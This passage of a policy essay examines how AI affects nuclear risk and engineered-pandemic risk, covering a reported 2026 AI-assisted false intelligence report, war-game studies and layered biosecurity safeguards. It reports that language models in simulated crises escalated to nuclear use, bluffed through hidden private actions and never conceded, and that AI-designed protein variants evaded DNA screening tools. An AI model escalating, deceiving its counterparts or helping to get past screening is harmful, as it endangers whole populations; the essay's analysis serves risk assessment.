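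Secrecy makes it harder for a threatened state to adapt. A rival can see new satellites or interceptors and start to respond, but an AI system that gets more out of existing intelligence may leave no visible sign. The threatened state might do nothing because it does not know about the breakthrough, or it might imagine one that never happened. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that an AGI race would make the threat to nuclear deterrence worse.

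There is also a defensive argument for racing. In Pimpale's account, the danger comes from a gap between rivals, so a country that fell behind might lose its deterrent. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, goes further, arguing that nuclear weapons protect states without comparable AI only for a time. If two countries advanced together, each could use AI to hide its own weapons as well as to search for the other's. That is a reason to keep up, but not to seek a large lead, because the resulting gap would make the other side afraid. A state that is behind may not even need to match its rival's AI, because many ways of protecting nuclear forces, such as building more decoys, are simple and relatively cheap.

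## Could AI errors in military intelligence and advice lead to nuclear use?

A government that trusts its deterrent could still start a nuclear war by mistake. Its leaders would decide whether to use nuclear weapons based on what their armed forces and advisers told them, and AI increasingly shapes that information.

AI can affect a crisis at several points before anyone considers a launch. Software helps radar and satellite operators tell missiles from harmless objects. Analysts use chatbots to combine intelligence and draw conclusions from it. Officers may ask AI to suggest responses, and commanders use it to choose targets in non-nuclear wars.

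An error by one AI system can pass to the next. Suppose a satellite photographs a fuel lorry and an AI system labels it a missile launcher. An analyst's chatbot combines the label with an intercepted message about a "delivery" and reports that an attack is near. Planning software suggests destroying the launcher, and commanders order a strike. The country under attack puts its nuclear forces on alert, which the first country detects, and the original error has now created a real danger.

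People can stop such an error if they have time to check. If three reviewers each catch 90% of errors independently, only one error in 1,000 gets past all of them. If they rush and each catches only 50%, one in eight gets through. And if all three read the same AI-written summary instead of the original intelligence, they will tend to miss the same errors, so three checks may be little better than one.

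### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, according to an American intelligence report. US forces prepared to intercept the ship, but the report was wrong. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on 18 September in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

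The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to help write this up as a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the armed forces. The familiar format apparently made the conclusion look as if it came from ordinary analysis.

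Officials caught the mistake just before the planned operation. When they looked more closely at the report, they found that the analyst had produced it with AI's help and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, according to the CNN passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but this looks like a misreading, since in CNN's text the analyst wrote the report.

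The evidence for some parts of the story is better than for others.

| Claim | CNN's evidence |
|---|---|
| US forces planned to intercept the ship | Four anonymous sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two of those sources |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two of those sources |
| The episode "almost started a war" | One source |

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Dozens of outlets repeated CNN's story, but their coverage adds no evidence. It is reasonable to believe that a false AI-assisted report led to preparations to board the ship, though no official has confirmed it.

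The claim about war is much weaker. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further than CNN's source and writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required the boarding to go ahead and cause an armed clash, the clash to grow into a war, and one side to use nuclear weapons. If the Americans had boarded, and each of the last three steps had a 10% chance of following from the one before, the chance of nuclear use would have been one in 1,000. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be far lower. But a one-in-1,000 risk would still be unacceptable for a mistake that armed forces might make several times a year.

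An earlier case suggests that such a mistake need not lead to fighting. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors eventually searched the ship and found none. China was furious, but the two countries did not fight. The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of error without AI. The 2026 case was more dangerous in one respect, because American forces were already at war in the region and preparing to board by force.

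### Why people trust a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, warns that leaders under stress are vulnerable to this bias, especially because AI systems often express confidence when they are wrong.

Some research on ordinary users supports this. Defense One (2026), a US military news site, reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots that flatter their users give them false confidence. Military analysts might be more careful than the people in these studies, because they have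 training and may face serious consequences for a mistake, although the analyst in the ship case apparently was not.

People sometimes overrule machines. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles than the handful on his screen. A modern AI system might produce a fluent explanation of why an enemy would fire only a few missiles, and an officer might find that harder to dismiss than a warning light, though nobody has tested this in a real warning centre.

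Automation bias is worse when people are in a hurry. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and decide how to respond. New hypersonic weapons could reduce this to less than ten minutes. They use AI-enabled navigation to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so the defender detects them later, even though they are not much faster than older long-range missiles.

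The article adds that people under pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and later rejected them. Kimball similarly worries that commanders will choose from a menu of software-generated responses and overlook creative alternatives. If Kennedy's advisers had been given only ten minutes and a list of targets, they might never have arrived at a naval blockade.

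AI can give leaders more time to decide when they use it to verify warnings. If software can analyse radar data in seconds instead of minutes, a president gains those minutes to think. The gain disappears if the other side uses AI to attack faster, or if commanders come to expect decisions at the speed of the software.

### War games with language models

Researchers have also tested what AI models do when they make the decisions themselves. An early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), had five models run simulated conflicts among eight invented countries. Most escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. Some began arms races, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. Companies have long since replaced those models, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

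Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more detailed game at King's College London with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, so it could bluff. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and occasionally an "accident" made a model's action more violent than it had chosen.

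Strategic nuclear attacks, the kind that could destroy a country, were rare, but the models showed little sign of the taboo that has discouraged human leaders from using nuclear weapons since 1945. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never made a concession or withdrew.

Nuclear weapons were used at least once in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%, mostly on the battlefield. News reports said that the models used nuclear weapons 95% of the time, but that figure is the share of games, not of decisions. An average game had about 16 turns and therefore about 31 decisions. If each decision were independent, a 9% chance of choosing a nuclear weapon each time would lead to nuclear use in 95% of games. The models may therefore have avoided nuclear weapons in most of their decisions, but the risk would still be serious if a single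 use could start a nuclear war.

Deadlines greatly changed how often the models won. GPT-5.2 lost all its games against the other two models when there was no time limit, but won 75% of those with one. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a time limit and only 33% of those with one. Payne describes one model that seemed passive without a deadline but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose. A defence ministry that tested that model only in scenarios without deadlines would have misjudged how it behaved in a crisis.

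In a third study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models single questions instead of playing out a crisis. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts, about half of them on escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and how they described the threat, and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Z.ai's GLM. Almost all of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Google's Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

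The inconsistency may matter more than the averages. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. An officer who asked for advice twice might therefore get two different recommendations, each with a plausible explanation, and use the one that matched what he already thought. The advice also varied by country, with seven of the eight models recommending nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that this might be strategically appropriate, since countries differ in what they can do without nuclear weapons.

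We cannot infer from these experiments how likely a government is to use nuclear weapons. The models' decisions had no real consequences, and no general or foreign minister could object to them. Payne's models played only against other models, so we do not know whether human players would have escalated as much under the same rules. In a 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same US–China crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but that game had no nuclear options.

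The games are better evidence about AI as an adviser. They show that a model's recommendations can change with a deadline, with the wording of a question or when the same question is asked again, and that two models that behave alike in one kind of crisis may differ in another. Armed forces would need to know this before using a model to draw up options. The best available models are already newer than those in the 2026 studies, so the studies' scores may not apply to them. A government using a newer model would have to repeat the tests.

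### Would a state let a machine launch nuclear weapons?

AI Frontiers argues that no government will hand a launch decision to AI. Nobody has data from past nuclear wars to train it on, and an enemy might manipulate its inputs. The article's main argument is that political leaders are confident in their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. Dictators are even less willing to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

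Armed forces also have less need for AI in nuclear war than in conventional war, where it is useful for finding thousands of moving targets. Planners choose the targets for most nuclear weapons long in advance. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, is the best reason to doubt that leaders will always insist on control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that it automatically transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer. Soviet leaders agreed to this in advance because they feared that an American attack would kill them before they could retaliate. However, the officer still had to make the final decision, so Perimeter is not a precedent for removing people from the launch process.

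A state might go further and let a machine launch automatically if it became more afraid of losing its ability to retaliate, or if it wanted to make its threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would destroy the country that made it. Automatic launch makes the threat more believable because leaders cannot lose their nerve at the last moment.

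Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens nuclear attacks on NATO countries that come to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down. These results suggest that a state might use automation to protect its gains from an invasion as well as to deter attacks, which was the main focus of earlier debate.

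The experiment shows why automation might tempt governments, but not that any will adopt it. Respondents had to accept that the automated system existed, whereas in a real crisis NATO would wonder whether Russia had secretly kept an off switch. If Russia had kept one, the threat would be little more credible than an ordinary one, but if it had not, a technical fault could destroy Russia. If the system had a 1% chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one such launch over 30 years would be about 26%. Most leaders would refuse that risk, but one who expected to lose power or be killed might not.

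AI Frontiers is probably right that full automation is unlikely, at least for now. But its argument gives much less reason to rule out automated warnings or delegating authority to junior officers, both of which would make a mistake more dangerous.

### Errors in conventional war

A conventional war between nuclear powers would give AI many more chances to make a serious mistake. AI Frontiers reports that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the war with Iran, using AI to track and analyse them. If 1% of those strikes had hit the wrong target, that would be more than 100 mistakes in four weeks.

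AI may not have caused the worst known mistake of that campaign. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, puts the deaths at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Some public reports blamed an AI targeting system that used outdated map data. But according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the Los Angeles Times reported that investigators had found two central failures: somebody missed an analyst's note that the building was a school, and the military's computer systems were not connected to each other. If so, people had the right information and failed to use it. AI may still have contributed by speeding up targeting so much that nobody had time to find the note.

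Iran has no nuclear weapons, but a similar error in a war with China or Russia could hit a site connected to their nuclear forces. The country attacked might then think the strike was the start of an attempt to disarm it. Kimball thinks autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, could provoke nuclear retaliation in this way. He writes that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan, although India denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. This suggests that leaders do not automatically treat such an attack as the start of a nuclear war, though one case is little guarantee of future restraint.

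Autonomous weapons could also react to each other faster than people can intervene. For example, two countries might send armed drones to patrol the same stretch of sea and program them to fire if the other side's drones seem about to attack. A sudden turn by one drone could then start a battle before either government knew about it. AI Frontiers warns that because rivals keep their systems' abilities secret, the first real encounter between these systems may also be the first test of how they interact.

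However, unmanned weapons can also make it easier to stop escalation. In 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Restraint would have been harder if a pilot had died. The danger is probably greatest if autonomous weapons mistakenly attack crewed ships or military bases, killing people and creating pressure for revenge.

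### How AI could prevent mistakes

Technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms. Agahi describes several ways AI might help operators recognise false alarms. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. AI could also compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or look for unusual readings that suggest a sensor has failed. During a crisis, it could combine more satellite and radar data than human analysts can examine in time.

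AI would be more useful for detecting a launch than for explaining it. Working out whether a launch is a test, an accident or an attack requires knowledge of the political situation, which may not appear in the sensor data.

More accurate warning systems could also make people less careful. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system produces 100 false alarms a year, and leaders have a one in 100,000 chance of acting on each. The yearly risk of a mistaken response is about 0.1%. Now suppose AI eliminates 90 of those alarms. If people trust the system no more than before, the risk falls to 0.01%. But if operators trust the remaining ten alarms more because the system is usually right, and the chance that leaders act on each rises to one in 5,000, the risk rises to 0.2%, twice the original level. The benefit of a more accurate system therefore depends on whether people keep checking it.

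Armed forces could get most of the benefit by using AI as a second opinion. A system that raised doubts about a warning, but could not issue one by itself, would give leaders a reason to wait. But an enemy might learn to make a real attack look like a false alarm, and a government worried about losing its missiles on the ground might not accept that risk.

### Is the race to blame?

American officials cite competition as a reason for haste. CNN reported that they think the United States must not fall behind in military AI, in case it has to fight China or another rival. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy" and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" so that the country would lead in military AI. According to The Jerusalem Post, the department also aims to give leading AI models to its three million military and civilian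 staff under the strategy.

The safeguards have not kept up. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable and reliable, and require Pentagon staff to exercise appropriate judgement when using it. But Schuler, citing CNN, reports that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, blamed this haste for the reported failures. In a letter described in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they asked inspectors general to investigate the ship incident and the Minab strike. They accused the administration of putting faster adoption ahead of effective governance, and criticised it for revoking a national security memorandum on AI and pressuring an AI company that did not want its products used in fully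 autonomous attacks. The senators belong to the opposition and relied on press reports, so their letter is a reason to investigate but not independent evidence.

Armed forces would want these tools even without a race. They have more data than their analysts can read, and AI can save money and staff. AI Frontiers notes that Iran and Israel also used AI in the 2026 war, although neither is a serious contender to build AGI. They had an immediate military need, as did the American forces fighting alongside Israel. An overworked analyst might ask a chatbot about a ship's cargo simply to save time.

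Rivalry with China is one of the Pentagon's stated reasons for adopting AI quickly, and haste makes it more likely that staff will use AI before anyone has agreed how to check it. But no public evidence shows that the acceleration strategy caused the analyst's mistake, or that a slower Pentagon would have prevented it. Defenders of the strategy can also argue that more advanced models make fewer errors, so faster progress could eventually make intelligence more reliable.

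But keeping up with China does not require the Pentagon to skip quick checks. In a few minutes, an analyst could label which conclusions came from AI and attach the original manifest. In the ship case, that might have let officials find the error before any aircraft took off.

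## Which safeguards against engineered pandemics hold up in a race?

A filter on an AI model makes only that model safer. If a competitor releases an equally capable model without a filter, an attacker can use that model instead. Other safeguards apply later, when someone tries to buy synthetic DNA, experiments in a laboratory or releases a pathogen. Most of these can work whichever developer is ahead, though they have their own problems.

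### Filters and access rules on AI models

AI companies combine filters, refusal training and checks on customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes this layering as general practice but warns that techniques that look promising now may not last. Companies also withhold some abilities. Owens (2026) reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that Claude designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. Anthropic does not offer such abilities for general use in its most capable model.

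There is little evidence that these safeguards prevent attacks. Anthropic's monitoring has caught a few suspicious users, but nobody can count the ones it missed.

The US government relies mainly on companies' promises. On 6 October 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) objects that companies still largely decide what their safeguards look like and when a risk is serious enough to act on. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce severe risks. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models that companies agree to share. China's official AI safety framework,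 updated in 2025, includes assistance with biological weapons in its list of AI's dangers, but it is guidance rather than law.

Filters work only if every developer with a capable model shows restraint. A law in one country cannot ensure that, because people anywhere can download a model published elsewhere. An international ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which Amodei urged the UN Security Council to support in the autumn of 2026, would not solve the problem either, because terrorists would ignore it.

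### Biological data and biological AI models

General chatbots come from a few large companies, but many biological AI models come from universities and research institutes that publish their work. Steph Guerra, lead author on RAND's August 2026 roadmap, told Owens that this open material worries her more than drug companies' data and tools, which are mostly private already. She wants tiered access that keeps most data open but limits the datasets most useful for a weapon to legitimate scientists.

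Restricting access to biological data would slow science. A student in a poor country might wait months for permission to use data that anyone can download today, and might never get it. Guerra proposes that governments fund large new collections of biological data for curing diseases and restrict only the most dangerous parts. That seems reasonable, but someone would have to decide which parts are dangerous, often before anyone has studied them.

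Developers can also build safeguards into their models. NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* recommends built-in screening and managed access, and warns that the race for AI dominance could become a race to the bottom on safety. Google DeepMind has tried a different approach with SynthID Bio, which watermarks AI-designed proteins. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, the watermark does not degrade the protein's function and is meant to make DNA suppliers more confident that what they ship is safe. It is only a proof of concept, and it would not help suppliers assess designs from developers who did not adopt it.

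Few binding rules exist so far. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor research that combines AI and biology but has not barred funding for it, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The EU's AI Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, so many academic biological models may fall outside it. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues observed in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) that researchers had done significant work on measuring the dangers of AI in biology but much less on practical steps to reduce them.

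Controls on models depend on developers just as filters do, but controls on data depend on them less, because developers cannot train models on data they cannot get. However, data controls work only for unpublished data, and a rival state could run the experiments and collect its own.

### Synthesis screening

An attacker could learn from an AI model how to make a pathogen but would still have to obtain the DNA. Panjabi points out that the attacker would also need equipment and a laboratory, and that AI has not yet removed these barriers. Synthesis screening is meant to keep attackers from buying that DNA. Before a supplier makes an order, software compares the sequence with a list of dangerous ones, and staff verify the customer's identity.

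The US government's first guidance on screening, published in 2010, was voluntary. Edward You, who represented the FBI in the discussions, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that officials wanted to know what people were ordering and why. They had more expertise on the first question and did much less about the second. With hindsight, he would have invited people who understood logistics and the relationships between suppliers and customers.

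A made-up example shows why the second question matters. Suppose one order in a million comes from someone planning an attack, and the software flags 99% of dangerous orders and 1% of harmless ones. Among a million orders, it would flag about 10,000 harmless ones and probably the dangerous one. Suppliers would then have to find the dangerous order by working out who the customers are and what they intend to do.

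American policy on screening has changed repeatedly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts how the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal funding, and how an executive order in 2025 cancelled that and left the future of screening uncertain. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements, which take full effect in October 2027:

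- Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
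- Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

The biggest improvement may be that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will check whether the screening works. Under the previous rules, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that NIST will now set standards and verify the screeners, and NTI adds that NIST will try to fool them with test orders. Reporting matters too, because a supplier that quietly refuses an order doesn't alert anyone else.

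The policy still has large gaps. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a future president could change it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, cites the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall, who notes that the policy applies only within the United States and does not cover machines that laboratories already own. She adds that DNA can also be altered without synthesizing it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

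Gene synthesis suppliers also face competitive pressure. Screening costs money, so companies that screen have had to compete with others that don't, as the policy itself acknowledges. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that mandatory screening would reverse this disadvantage, because companies that refused to comply would lose access to the world's largest market. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole market, and researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for one in June in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Both chambers of Congress have bills, and NTI wants legislators to combine them early in 2027, but Panjabi wrote in October that the Senate bill had not advanced since January.

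American rules might also spread abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks foreign suppliers may adopt them, even without a treaty, to keep selling to American customers. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 restricts purchases of certain equipment and biological agents but does not itself set up a system for screening DNA orders.

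Synthesis screening can work even if AI developers show no restraint, because a supplier can stop an order whether the customer got advice from ChatGPT, an unguarded open-weight model or a textbook. But screeners have to keep up with AI. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes an experiment in which protein-design software produced variants of dangerous sequences that existing screening tools did not reliably catch. The researchers then patched the gap. A faster race would leave defenders less time to find and fix the next gap.

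Nobody knows how many attacks screening has prevented, so its supporters set targets for coverage and accuracy instead. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% refers to suppliers that screen, and all suppliers are the same size, meeting both targets would catch about 72% of dangerous orders. That would help greatly, but it would not be enough without other safeguards.

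### Laboratory oversight

Laboratory rules mainly prevent accidents and discourage scientists from doing needlessly dangerous work. In July 2026 the Trump administration ended federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which generally means altering pathogens in ways that make them more harmful, easier to spread or able to infect new species. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a government board will review proposed studies, and scientists must keep checking whether their own work has become dangerous.

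The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad definition of banned research could hamper the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer would rather invest in safer facilities and better training. The administration can reply that the policy exempts the development of essential medical products. Scientists often prepare for a disease by studying how it might change, so much will depend on how the board interprets terms like "dangerous".

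The National Institutes of Health also proposed new safety rules in August. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the agency's oversight from genetic engineering to all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk work. The American rules are mostly tied to federal funding, although officials are considering how to regulate private research. In Britain and the EU, safety rules on genetically modified organisms also apply to private laboratories. China's Biosecurity Law requires official approval for experiments with the most dangerous pathogens.

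None of these rules depends on AI developers. But they do little to stop a terrorist, who would not apply for a grant, or a government that wants to hide its work. They also depend on laboratories to show restraint, and laboratories may be tempted to cut corners if AI speeds up their competitors' research.

### Detecting an outbreak

If someone releases a pathogen, health officials need to notice quickly. They can look for unusual patterns in hospital visits, test patients and analyse sewage for genetic traces of disease. AI could help by combining this data and spotting changes people would miss.

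Small delays in detecting an outbreak matter because cases can grow exponentially early on. If cases double every four days, an outbreak that officials discover 12 days later is eight times as large. If officials find it early, they may still be able to trace and isolate the people infected.

Good data can also prevent an overreaction. In 2023 Panjabi's team learned that a worrying animal virus had infected two members of a family abroad, and the national security adviser asked whether to tell President Biden immediately. The team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the sign of a real emergency. They compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those from earlier years, found nothing unusual, and advised waiting.

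Governments have improved disease surveillance since COVID-19, but not consistently. An EU directive that took effect in 2025 will require member states to monitor sewage for certain diseases. Britain promised a national biosurveillance network in 2023, and China revised its infectious disease law in 2025 to strengthen early warning. In the United States, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) called on President Trump to restore the White House's biodefence capacity and update the national strategies.

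Outbreak detection does not depend on any AI developer's restraint, and it works for natural diseases and accidents as well as attacks. But it helps only after people have been infected. A warning also achieves little if officials ignore it or have no way to slow the disease.

### Vaccines, protective equipment and cleaner air

AI may help defenders most by speeding up the design of vaccines and drugs. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) made AI its sixteenth technology priority and called for investment in better diagnosis, faster development of medical treatments and safer models. One author, You, similarly thinks people should pay at least as much attention to what AI can do for biosecurity as to the threats it poses.

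However, testing and manufacturing often take longer than design. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Regulators first authorised it in December. Testing and manufacturing took most of the time between, and many people in poor countries waited another year or more for a dose. Even an AI system that designed a perfect vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days. AI could still help with trials and manufacturing, but it cannot make a patient's immune system respond faster or build a factory overnight.

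Governments are therefore trying to shorten the other steps. In 2021 the G7 countries endorsed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Since 2023 the EU has reserved factory capacity for up to 325 million doses a year, and a Moderna plant in Britain could make up to 250 million in an emergency. China authorised its first home-grown mRNA vaccine in 2023. The United States has moved partly in the other direction, cancelling 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million in August 2025.

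Even 100 days might be too long to wait for a vaccine. As an illustration, ten cases that double every five days would become about 10 million in that time. If protective equipment and cleaner air slowed the doubling to every ten days, there would be only about 10,000. Vaccines therefore work much better alongside measures that slow the disease's spread from the start.

Tight-fitting masks, air filters and better ventilation can reduce the spread of nearly any airborne disease before anyone has identified it, which makes them especially useful against a pathogen that AI helped to design. They also work whether or not AI companies show restraint. But masks protect only people who have and wear them, and better air systems are expensive to install in millions of buildings. In 2023, the US engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for reducing airborne infection indoors, but building owners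 have to follow it only where local rules adopt it. These measures would also do little against a disease that spreads through food or insects.

Pessimists argue that attackers will stay ahead anyway. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a RAND team's view that biology now favours the attacker, because defenders must stop every dangerous pathogen while an attacker needs only one to get through. Defenders have more money, better laboratories and no need to hide, though cheaper technology and AI could erode that advantage. The pessimists are probably right that nobody can count on a vaccine arriving in time, which strengthens the case for preventing attacks and preparing protection in advance.

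Faster AI would bring vaccine design and perhaps outbreak detection sooner, as supporters of racing argue, but filters in buildings, stocks of masks and spare factories mostly require money and time. A race brings dangerous abilities sooner without shortening the time needed to build these physical defences by nearly as much.

### Why layers help if filters fail

Guerra argues for layers of defence that reinforce each other instead of a search for one perfect safeguard. In a hypothetical example with three layers, model filters stop half of all attempts, synthesis screening stops 70% of the rest, and investigators stop half of what remains. The last column covers the case where a developer releases an equally capable model without filters.

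| Layers in place | Attempts that succeed if filters hold | Attempts that succeed if filters fail |
|---|---|---|
| Filters only | 50% | 100% |
| Filters and screening | 15% | 30% |
| Filters, screening and investigators | 7.5% | 15% |

If the filters fail, the share of attacks that succeed doubles in every row. That adds 50 percentage points when filters are the only layer, but only 7.5 when all three layers are in place. The other layers are so valuable in a race because they limit how much damage one careless developer can do.

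The example assumes that the layers fail independently. A highly capable AI system might help an attacker get past several layers at once, which would make the true benefit smaller. The example also leaves out governments, which can make their own DNA and employ their own scientists.

### The 2026 proposals

The RAND roadmap, as ScholarPeer describes it, sorts potential attackers into six types, from individuals with few resources to states almost as advanced in AI and biology as the United States. It recommends nine measures that limit information, restrict materials, detect misuse or deter attackers. States are harder to block than lone attackers but easier to deter. RAND also wants AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to pool their warning signs. A strange question to a chatbot and an unusual DNA order might each look harmless, but together they could justify an investigation.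 Competing companies may be reluctant to share such information, so a government might have to collect it.

*Deterrence by Resilience*, the Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, covers much more of what happens after a release than RAND's roadmap, which concentrates on stopping the release. It has chapters on preventing, detecting and attributing attacks, on emergency response, and on making industry and other countries more resilient. Preparedness can also deter attacks, since an attacker has less to gain if a country can contain the disease quickly. Both documents make this argument.

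This difference in emphasis matters most for accidents, which nobody can deter. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises in which 119 participants dealt with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus while states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Gronvall also favours preparedness and calls for more spending on vaccines and hospitals because these would help in any pandemic.

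RAND's roadmap also covers only disasters at least about ten times the scale of COVID-19. Based on the official count of about seven million COVID-19 deaths, that threshold is about 70 million, so the roadmap might exclude a pandemic that killed 60 million people, the toll in a fictional NTI exercise. The focus on the worst cases is understandable, but it may undervalue defences that would mostly prevent smaller pandemics.

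Panjabi focuses more on when to act. He wants officials to decide in advance what evidence would show that AI is making it easier to turn knowledge into a working weapon, and how they would respond.

| Evidence Panjabi is watching for | Action he pairs with it |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators test AI models before release |
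| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers add watermarks and tracing to biological design tools |
| AI greatly reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Screening expands among DNA suppliers, remotely operated laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesisers |

Agreeing on triggers could stop governments from ignoring a real warning or panicking over a misleading test score. But some of Panjabi's actions have to come before the evidence. Without tracing, for example, a supplier might never learn that AI had generated a sequence.

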